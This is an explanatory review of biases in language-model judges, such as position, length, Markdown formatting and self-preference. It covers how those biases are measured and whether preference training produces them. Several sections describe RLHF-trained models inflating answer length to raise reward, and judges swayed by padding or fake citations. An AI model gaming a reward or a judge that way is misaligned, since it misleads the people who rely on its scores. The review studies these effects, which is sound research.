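# Biases of language-model judges and their roots in preference training

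## What is a language-model judge, and how can preference training affect it?

A language-model judge is a language model that scores answers, or chooses between them, in place of a human rater. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, rank models on benchmarks and label data for further training, mainly because human raters are slow and expensive. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) puts the price of one comparison at about $0.75 for a person and $0.05 for a model.

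Judges also favour some answers for reasons other than quality. They tend to prefer answers that are long, heavily formatted or confident, and some prefer whichever answer they see first, or whichever they see second. A common explanation is preference training, in which a chat model learns from choices that people or other models make between answers. If the people choosing tend to prefer longer answers, the model may learn that preference and apply it when it grades. But a bias can also come from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, on general text), the model's architecture or the wording of the grading prompt.

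*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and introduced two benchmarks to test it. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor sends one prompt to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply; it gathered around 30,000 votes in its first month. On the first turn of MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Arena votes soon became a standard for evaluating cheaper automatic tests. One such test, Arena-Hard, has GPT-4 compare each model's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with baseline answers (described in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, 2024).

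Zheng and colleagues also named the first biases: position bias, verbosity bias (here called length bias) and "self-enhancement bias", now usually called self-preference, which their data were too limited to confirm. They trusted language-model judges because such models "are often trained with RLHF", reinforcement learning from human feedback, and so already share human preferences to a large extent. But if this training passes on people's good judgement, it could also pass on their weaknesses and so bias the judge.

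### One request, two answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The short one is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The long one makes much the same three points in 41 words, with mentions of jogging, resistance training and cortisol. A judge can grade these answers in several formats.

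In the single-score format, the judge receives one answer at a time. A typical prompt, from *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024), instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities including depth and "level of detail", and give a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. Whoever runs the test then compares the two answers' ratings.

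In the pairwise format, the judge receives two answers, labelled A and B, and returns A, B or a tie. Saito and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compares two travel posts about Hawaii. In its explanation, GPT-4 praises both posts and then chooses B as "more detailed".

A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) uses five (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth), and the judge scores each from 1 to 5. The judge then gives a separate final verdict, which does not have to match the scores. Zheng and colleagues also tried adding a reference solution to the prompt, which helps when the judge might get the mathematics wrong.

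The number of comparisons in pairwise grading grows quickly, from 45 possible pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. Single scores scale better but can miss small differences, and they may shift when the judge model changes. The format also limits which biases can occur, since a judge that sees one answer at a time can't favour an answer for being first or second.

### From choices to a trained model

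Preference training usually comes after pretraining and instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests and answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked several of the tuned model's answers. Each ranking yields pairs of answers in which one is "chosen" and the other "rejected".

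The next step is to fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a single score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores mean an even chance that a rater picks A. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to 73%, and 2 points to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The labels record which answer the rater picked, but not why. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the best fit gives the longer answer a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

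In the last step, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the model near its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact optimum, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score. This can magnify a mild preference. With β at 0.1, the 0.41-point lead in the example multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by about 58. Real training only approximates the optimum, but the example shows how a 60–40 preference among raters could become a nearly fixed habit in the model's writing.

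Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. Solving the same equation for r gives an answer's score in terms of the ratio of its new to its old probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that request. That term cancels in r(A) − r(B), so the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the language model's own probabilities. Developers can therefore train the model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The trained model still has an implicit reward, which *RMGAP* (2026) uses to score answers alongside ordinary reward models.

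The choices can also come from a language model. GPT-4o judged the pairs for one round of DPO on Microsoft's Phi-4, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Training on a judge's choices can pass its preferences on to the new model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer, on average, than one trained to prefer whichever answer came from the larger model. Other methods also shape models after pretraining. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, describe current models as learning mainly from written rubrics, written principles and automatic checkers.

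### How a taste in the data can reach a judge

There are three routes from preference data to a verdict, and they differ in how much they leave to be explained.

A reward model can be used as a judge. In the formal definitions given in *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a reward model maps a request and one answer to a number, while a generative judge maps a request and two answers to probabilities over verdicts. Any bias the reward model learned from its training pairs appears directly in its scores. The usual reward model cannot have position bias because it scores each answer independently (*JudgeBench*, 2024).

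Developers can also train a language model to judge by tuning it on preference labels. Zheng and colleagues tried this early on with Vicuna-13B, a small open chat model, using votes from Chatbot Arena. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several later examples, including JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained from Google's Gemma 4 by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +4 for ranking the right answer first and −8 for a verdict that the software cannot read. This kind of training shapes the judge's verdicts directly, so a bias in the labels can easily carry over to them.

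Finally, preference training can affect a judge that is an ordinary chat model prompted to evaluate answers, as GPT-4 was in the study by Zheng and colleagues. In the simplest case, preference training taught the model which answers to write but never rewarded it for its verdicts.

### The missing step for a prompted judge

DPO trains a model to assign a higher probability to the chosen answer to a request and a lower probability to the rejected one. When the same model acts as a judge, both answers are in its prompt, and its output may be a single letter. A model that has learned to write long answers will not necessarily favor long answers when it judges. Both tasks use the same weights, so what the model learns about writing could affect its judging, but researchers have to demonstrate that it does.

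A language model's judgments do not always agree with what it writes. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) defined a test in which a model produces an answer, then says in a separate call whether that answer is correct. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran a broader set of such tests on ten frontier models. In one, a model wrote a right answer with a deliberately faulty justification and then had to recognise it as one. GPT-4o was consistent every time, while GPT-5 did no better than chance.

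The gap between how a model judges and how it behaves can depend on its training after pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked models which action was right in a moral dilemma and, in a separate call, what they would do. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 sometimes chose a different action from the one it judged right, whereas Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 built on the same pretrained weights, showed no detectable gap. The study tested moral choices, not grading, but its results make it unsafe to infer how a model judges from how it behaves.

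Other results make a transfer more credible. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, had models predict a coin flip in a user's message, where one outcome would lead the user to request a harmless task and the other a harmful one. A neutral predictor would give each outcome an even chance. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, stayed near neutral through instruction tuning, then shifted sharply towards the harmless outcome at the DPO stage. A preference about the assistant's conduct had affected the model's predictions of what somebody else would write. A sister model whose DPO pairs contrasted strong and weak reasoning showed no such shift, so the content of the pairs seems to matter. Nguyen did not test whether the preference also affects how models grade responses.

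Models that are better at writing answers also tend to be better at judging them. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models as writers and again as judges, using GPT-4o's judgments as the standard for both. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.97 on another. These figures exclude more than half the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its verdict on them when the answers swapped places. Two equally skilled judges can still prefer different kinds of answers.

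Predictability may explain the transfer. Most judges in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text to which the judge assigns high probability, regardless of who wrote it. Preference training raises the probability of the kinds of answer that raters chose, which might be enough to make the trained model favour them when it acts as a judge. Predictability seems to be only part of the explanation, though. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and a judge's preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted on a coding benchmark even among the most predictable outputs.

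### Rival sources and the evidence that separates them

Pretraining may already have taught the model to associate length or formatting with quality, because careful writing on the web is often long and well formatted. Instruction tuning may also teach this association if its example answers are long and tidy. Zheng and colleagues thought position bias might come from the training data or from the architecture, since these models read strictly from left to right.

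The wording of the prompt also affects a judge's verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11%. Much of its apparent position bias was therefore a preference for the name "Assistant A". A prompt that lists "level of detail" among its criteria may also produce some length bias simply because the judge follows the instruction. The Phi-4 prompt, by contrast, told GPT-4o not to penalise an answer for being too detailed or too concise unless the question had asked for a particular level of detail.

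Researchers have three main ways to separate these sources. The simplest is to check whether a judge's bias matches a pattern in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often chosen and rejected answers in a training set showed a feature such as list formatting, and checked whether reward models trained on that data favoured it. Saito and colleagues made a similar argument about GPT-4. They noted that human raters in a public dataset leaned towards longer answers and that OpenAI's own data might do the same, but left the cause "up for debate". A match is weak evidence by itself, since pretraining text could lean the same way. Another way is to compare judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in a Skywork judge but found it in three others, and suggested that training might explain the difference. This evidence is also hard to interpret,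 because separately built models differ in many other ways.

A comparison before and after preference training is more informative, provided that the rest of the test stays the same. But a base model, which has only been pretrained, may not answer a grading prompt with a verdict. Reblitz-Richardson's moral test therefore measures the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters, across eight orderings of the options. If less than half the total probability falls on those letters, the model is treated as not engaging with the question. Even with this method, removing the usual chat formatting from Ai2's two chat models reversed the direction of the measured gap in scenarios with nothing at stake. Researchers who compare a base model in plain text with a chat model in its normal format could therefore mistake an effect of formatting for an effect of training.

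This comparison is still needed even when researchers can examine a judge's internals. Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the internal activations of 41 judges and located pathways that carry position and length bias, but a pathway's location does not show which stage of training produced it.

The strongest evidence comes from changing the preference data. Researchers keep the starting model and training method fixed, alter the preference pairs, retrain, and measure the bias again. Bharadwaj and colleagues did a version of this by adding pairs in which the rejected answer had more of a given feature. If the bias shrinks, preference data can control it, but the bias may still have come from elsewhere, because the added pairs could also suppress a bias learned in pretraining. To show that preference data created a bias, researchers would need to train some copies of a model on data that favors the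 feature and others on data that doesn't, and find the bias only in the copies trained on the data that favors it.

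## How are judge biases measured, and how large are they now?

Researchers can measure a judge's bias by swapping the order of two answers, editing one feature of an answer and leaving the rest alone, or checking whether a feature correlates with the judge's verdicts on unedited answers. These methods sometimes give very different results for the same judge, especially for length bias.

### Swapping the order of the answers

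Researchers test for position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. Suppose a judge compares answers from two models, X and Y, to 100 questions and never returns a tie. X wins 70 comparisons when its answer comes first and 50 when it comes second, so Y wins the other 50 when its answer comes first. The answer shown first therefore wins 70 + 50 = 120 of the 200 comparisons, or 60%. A common measure of position bias is the distance between this share and an even split, which here is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

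X won 20 fewer pairs when it moved to second place, so at least 20 pairs must have flipped, meaning that a different answer won when the order changed. But as many as 80 could have flipped. If the judge chose whichever answer came first in 50 pairs, whichever came second in 30, and X both times in the remaining 20, X would win 70 pairs when first and 50 when second. The position bias would still be 0.10 because flips in opposite directions cancel out, so researchers also need the flip rate.

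Real judges show the same pattern. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 human-labelled pairs of answers in seven languages. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B had almost no net preference for either slot, yet they kept only 78% and 68% of their verdicts when the answers were swapped. Small models can be much less stable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that swapping the answers led to inconsistent verdicts in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

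*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest audit so far. It collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026, using MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Models from the same company could differ widely, with Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring 0.125. MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of 0.020 but changed 18% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped.

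Some of these figures do not fit Norman and colleagues' formula, which is the distance from an even split used above. Without ties, a bias of 0.192 requires flips on at least 38% of pairs, but the reported flip rate for Qwen 3 8B is 19%. The published bias may instead be the net share of pairs that flip towards one slot, which is twice what the formula gives, or ties may have affected the calculation. Either way, comparing the audit's figures directly with those from other studies is risky.

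The audit also shows that a judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would have perfect test-retest reliability. Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons three to five times at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. The two judges with the highest test-retest reliability, Qwen 3 8B (0.992, where 1 is perfect) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.988), also had the most position bias.

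A judge's verdicts can also change at random, and a swap test counts some of those changes as position effects. To correct for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after a swap or other edit. The correction matters for a model like Claude Haiku 5.5, which changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of questions when it received the same prompt again.

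After this correction, swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It changed 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, which are older. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight new typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All eight had position bias, and in the worst case a swap changed 24 in 100 verdicts beyond chance.

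Results also depend on the task. In the audit, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one answer is objectively correct, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 4% to 2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a benchmark of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which the order of the summaries affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders in 794 of them, and it chose whichever came first in only one.

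Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of identical answers, which removes any difference in quality, and found a position bias of at most 0.04. One of those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.125 in the audit. A judge can call identical answers a tie, so this test can miss a bias that appears only when the answers differ and the choice is close.

### Agreement with people

Researchers often validate a judge by counting how often it agrees with people. But two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

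κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In the audit, judges that agreed with people on about 85% of MT-Bench pairs had a kappa near 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (A, B and tie). Correcting for chance at that rate would only reduce 0.85 to (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the 85% figure excludes every pair that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them.

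In Soumik's sample of 400 MT-Bench pairs, people called 97 a tie, while Gemini 2.5 Pro called only 12 a tie. A judge that matched people on 85% of the other 303 pairs, and on none of the ties, would agree with them on about 64% of the full sample, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's actual 66%. The label counts give a chance agreement of 0.376, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa is (0.660 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376) = 0.455. A judge with a kappa at this level may therefore usually pick the answer people prefer, but rarely call a tie when people do.

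Kappa also varies with the benchmark. Across the 21 judges in the audit, it ranged from 0.376 to 0.511 on MT-Bench and from 0.271 to 0.875 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a good result on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict a good result on another.

Comparing judges with one another can reveal shared errors. The five most accurate judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues agreed with one another more than with people (average kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). On 9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and it differed from the human label. In more than half of these, people saw a tie but the judges all preferred the same answer. Shared biases could explain such errors, but kappa does not show which features of the answers are responsible.

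### Changing one feature at a time

Counterfactual pairs can identify which feature biases a judge. A researcher makes two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in one feature, such as length. An unbiased judge should call them a tie or choose each version about equally often. Skew and miscalibration, two measures that a later section applies to formatting, jargon and flattery, rely on such pairs.

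Soumik built a set of these pairs for an April 2026 study of ways to reduce judge bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers without adding facts, which raised their average length from 64 to 178 words. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Without ties, a score of +0.44 means the judge chose the longer version in 36 pairs and the shorter one in 14.

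On the padded pairs, where a positive score means a preference for the longer version, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. To test whether the judges could recognise useful length, Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. Every judge, including Claude, chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

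These scores are rough. With 50 pairs and no ties, the standard error is about 0.14, so the results for Claude and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance. In 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was also shorter than the original. The scores also depend on the grading prompt. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores, and ran each comparison in both orders, Claude's score moved from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28.

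Formatting had a larger effect than length for four of the five judges. The same study compared 50 answers in Markdown, a markup for headings, lists and bold text, with plain-prose versions of the same content. Averaged over both presentation orders, the preference for Markdown ranged from +0.10 for GPT-4o to +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Part of the preference for Markdown could reflect a real advantage in readability. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for it was +1.00 on mathematics and reasoning questions but only +0.25 on creative writing. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each compared 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for every judge except GPT-4o. This suggests the judges favor Markdown more than people do, but the evidence is weak because the two annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs.

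Counterfactual pairs can mislead if the edit changes more than the intended feature. Lukassen and colleagues used padded answers from CALM, an earlier collection of bias tests. GPT-4-Turbo wrote these answers from a prompt that told it to add redundant sentences and keep the original style. But one padded answer to a simple arithmetic question includes "it's like, presto, the pen's a dollar, dude". A judge may reject this answer because of its tone rather than its length.

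The measured bias also depends on which answer is edited. CALM pads only the worse answer, so a judge that dislikes padding will choose the better answer more often and look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answer as well, and found that all five of the 2026 judges were biased against padding, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured it. Fake citations had an even clearer effect on the typed decision models. Adding one to the worse answer raised the median model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, and adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%.

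Marking down padding may not be a fault. The two answers to each question in this test were meant to be equally correct and complete, and to differ only in clarity and coherence. Padding the better answer could make it less clear and so remove its advantage. The same problem affects the test of emotional tone, another cue that still changes the 2026 judges' verdicts. Only human ratings of the edited answers could show how much of the effect is bias.

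### Length in natural answers

The remaining method uses unedited model answers and calculates the correlation between a feature and the judge's verdicts. Length bias is hard to isolate this way because longer answers are often better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was also the higher-quality one in 99.3% of the original comparisons, so a judge that only counted words would have chosen the better one almost every time. People also tended to prefer longer answers in *RSI Arena* (2026), choosing them in 72% of 999 decisive votes. That share rose from 57% when the lengths were similar to 81% when they were furthest apart.

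The verdicts of a judge that agrees with people should therefore correlate positively with length, even if the judge has no length bias. Yet on MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between answers A and B was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. If every pair had the same length gap, a judge with a correlation of 0.011 would choose the longer answer about 50.5% of the time, and a judge with a correlation of 0.20 would choose it 60% of the time.

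These near-zero correlations are hard to believe. They would mean that length and quality are almost unrelated in MT-Bench's answers, or that all 21 judges penalize length by just enough to cancel the relationship. The values are also smaller than expected by chance. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error alone would typically move a judge's measured correlation about 0.02 away from a true value of zero. The judges' results are not independent, since they graded the same answers and often agreed, but most of the published values are below 0.005.

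A mistake in combining the two answer orders could produce such numbers. When the answers swap places, the length difference between the first and second answer changes sign, and so does the verdict of a consistent judge. If the calculation reverses the verdict but keeps the original length difference, the two results for each consistent pair cancel out, and only the flipped pairs affect the correlation. With a flip rate of 10%, sampling error would then be about 0.006, which is close to the published values. Norman and colleagues do not explain how they combined the orders, so this is only a possible explanation. The individual verdicts, which they plan to release, could confirm this or rule it out.

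All five of Soumik's judges were also in the audit, so the choice of models cannot explain why the audit and the padding test disagree. Differences in prompts and dates might account for some of the gap, since he ran his tests between April and June 2025 and providers can update models without changing their names. The studies also tested different kinds of length, since the padding test added words with little content, while the extra length in the audit's answers may carry useful information.

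Comparing judges with people on the same natural answers helps to separate length bias from quality. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. For overall quality, there was almost no difference between judges and people when the answers' lengths were within 25% of each other. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured it by 9.1 percentage points more than people did. Three of Soumik's judges were in this study too:

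| Judge | Score for longer version of the same answer | Length correlation in the audit | Choice of longer natural answer, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 | +9.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 | +2.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 | +6.6 points |

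Claude Sonnet 4 did not favour padding, but it chose longer natural answers more often than people did. Both could be true if the judge ignores empty repetition but gives more credit than people do for extra detail. The comparison with people is a better guide to length bias than the audit's correlation, but only one person labelled each pair, with a second reviewing the label, and longer answers still differ from shorter ones in content. All twelve judges also date from 2024 or 2025, so the comparison doesn't show whether the 2026 models that mark down padding still overvalue long answers that add detail.

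## Do judges favour long answers because preference training rewarded length?

Preference training could give a judge a length bias. Raters choose the longer answer slightly more often than the shorter one, so a reward model trained on their choices gives longer answers higher scores. A chat model trained on those scores writes longer answers, and it may then favour long answers when someone uses it as a judge. There is good evidence for the steps up to the chat model writing longer answers, though much of it comes from small models. There is weaker evidence that this training also makes the model favour long answers as a judge.

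### A slight lean in the labels

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced length through most of this chain. They used RLHF to train Llama-7B, a small open model, on three datasets whose labels come from different sources. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack pairs answers from technical forums and treats the one with more upvotes as chosen. RLCD has no raters; a model writes both replies in a dialogue, and the reply it was told to make unhelpful, for example, counts as rejected.

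| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the chosen answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
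| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In other datasets, chosen answers are also longer than rejected ones, but only slightly. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that chosen answers were about 5% longer in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and about 8% longer in a set of Reddit summaries. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

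### How a small advantage decides every choice

Suppose annotators compare answers that differ only in length, and choose the longer one 55% of the time. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 in log-odds, which accurately reflects a weak preference. But developers often have a chat model write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If those answers differ only in length, the longest always wins, because the selection depends on which score is highest and not on the size of the gap.

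Reinforcement learning is less abrupt, and its effect depends on the penalty strength β. Suppose the model starts out writing the long and the short answer equally often. With β at 1, the optimal model writes the long answer 55% of the time, the same rate at which annotators prefer it. That share rises to 60% with β at 0.5, 88% at 0.1, and 98% at 0.05.

Park and colleagues used the last three of these values when they trained Pythia 2.8B, another small open model, with DPO. The answers grew longer as β fell, as the formula predicts. They were also about twice as long as the answers in the training data. The example can't explain this, because it allows only two lengths and both occur in the data.

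This seems to happen because the learned reward extrapolates. The DPO model's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length accounted for 30–46% of the variation in reward on answers that the trained model wrote. A developer who checked for length bias only on the original pairs would have missed most of it.

### What reward models learn

Singhal and colleagues had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length within each set. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. A weak preference for length in the labels, which favoured the longer answer 56–63% of the time, could still produce correlations this high, because a correlation measures how consistently the reward rises with length rather than how much it rises. For instance, a reward model that had learned only the 0.20 lead in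 the example would always rank the longer answer higher.

Length also seems to be one of the few features these models learned easily. Over several rounds of training, the reward models continued to score both answers nearly equally in most pairs. Where they became confident, they mostly favoured the longer answer, including in pairs where that was the wrong choice. On WebGPT, the finished reward model was only about 6 points more accurate than always picking the longer answer.

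In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a reward model trained on the Helpful and Harmless data. They scored 4,000 answers from an instruction-tuned model, and the scores rose strongly with length. They treat length as a confounder because annotators may favour longer text, and longer text may also contain more of what annotators want.

Changing the labels gives more direct evidence. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length, the correlation fell to about −0.1 on WebGPT and Stack but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. The imbalance in the labels was therefore necessary for the correlation on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, something else associated with length must have sustained it, perhaps the difference between replies to a normal prompt and replies to a prompt asking for bad ones.

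### What the chat model learns

RLHF lengthened the answers in all three settings, and more than doubled their length on WebGPT. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Almost none of the gain remained on WebGPT, and about a quarter remained on RLCD. About half remained on Stack, possibly because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

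This method has a weakness on WebGPT because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, which left little to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty, which kept the answers shorter. Length still explained about 85% of the gain, meaning that this share disappeared when answers of similar length were compared. Some of the longer answers' reward could nevertheless have come from better content.

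Another experiment replaced the reward model with a reward based only on length. An answer got full marks at a target length (156 tokens on WebGPT) and fewer marks the further it was from the target. A panel of simulated annotators built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's about as often as it preferred answers from ordinary RLHF. The learned reward model therefore added very little beyond what rewarding length alone achieved.

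Whether reinforcement learning makes a model's text longer or shorter depends on the reward. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained one model to write summaries that people would prefer and another to write summaries consistent with the source. The first model's summaries doubled in length, although the chosen summaries in its data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. The second model's summaries became shorter.

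The doubling also persisted when Eisenstein and colleagues averaged the scores of five reward models, each pretrained from a different random start. If all five pretraining runs lead to the same result, an accident in one of them can't be the cause. The five models shared the same type of pretraining text and the same preference data, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Newer models still write longer answers when training rewards length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, while a reward that accounted for length kept it at 1,178. Such corrections can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues found that a length penalty made a small Llama model overconfident.

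### Does the habit carry over to judging?

None of these experiments used the newly trained model as a judge. The evidence on judging comes from finished chat models, and researchers usually don't know what preference data those models were trained on.

Saito and colleagues first had the open model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each of three creative-writing prompts. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers in both orders. It tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the gap in length was large. The longer answers may have been better, so the next experiment used people's choices as the standard.

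This experiment used pairs from the Helpful and Harmless data. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually agreed with people who chose the longer answer, and much less often with people who chose the shorter one. Saito and colleagues define verbosity bias as the judge's rate of disagreement when people chose the shorter answer, minus its rate of disagreement when they chose the longer one. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. If a judge with GPT-4's score agreed with 80% of people's choices of a longer answer, it would agree with 47% of their choices of a shorter one.

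Because people make mistakes, this measure can show a length bias in a judge that has none. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, and people pick the better answer 75% of the time regardless of length. They will choose the longer answer in 55% of pairs. A judge that always picks the better answer will disagree with 33% of their choices of a shorter answer but only 18% of their choices of a longer one, which gives it a score of 0.15. If the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, the same judge scores 0.31, close to GPT-4's score. Saito and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with GPT-4 having a stronger preference for long answers than people do, but does not establish it.

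Other results from the same period don't suggest that RLHF gives every judge the same preference for long answers. Saito and colleagues describe a test in which Zheng and colleagues added repeated items to an answer containing a list. The padding fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10%.

The simulated annotators in Singhal and colleagues' study did not reward length for its own sake either. As a control, the study sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On RLCD this doubled the average length, from 59 to 117 tokens, but the longer answers won only 52% of comparisons. On WebGPT they won 48%, while answers from a model trained on length alone won 56% despite being shorter. Stack was the exception, where the longest of eight won 57%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged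 repetition, so the trained model learned to reach the target length by writing more descriptively. The judges may have preferred its answers for the added description.

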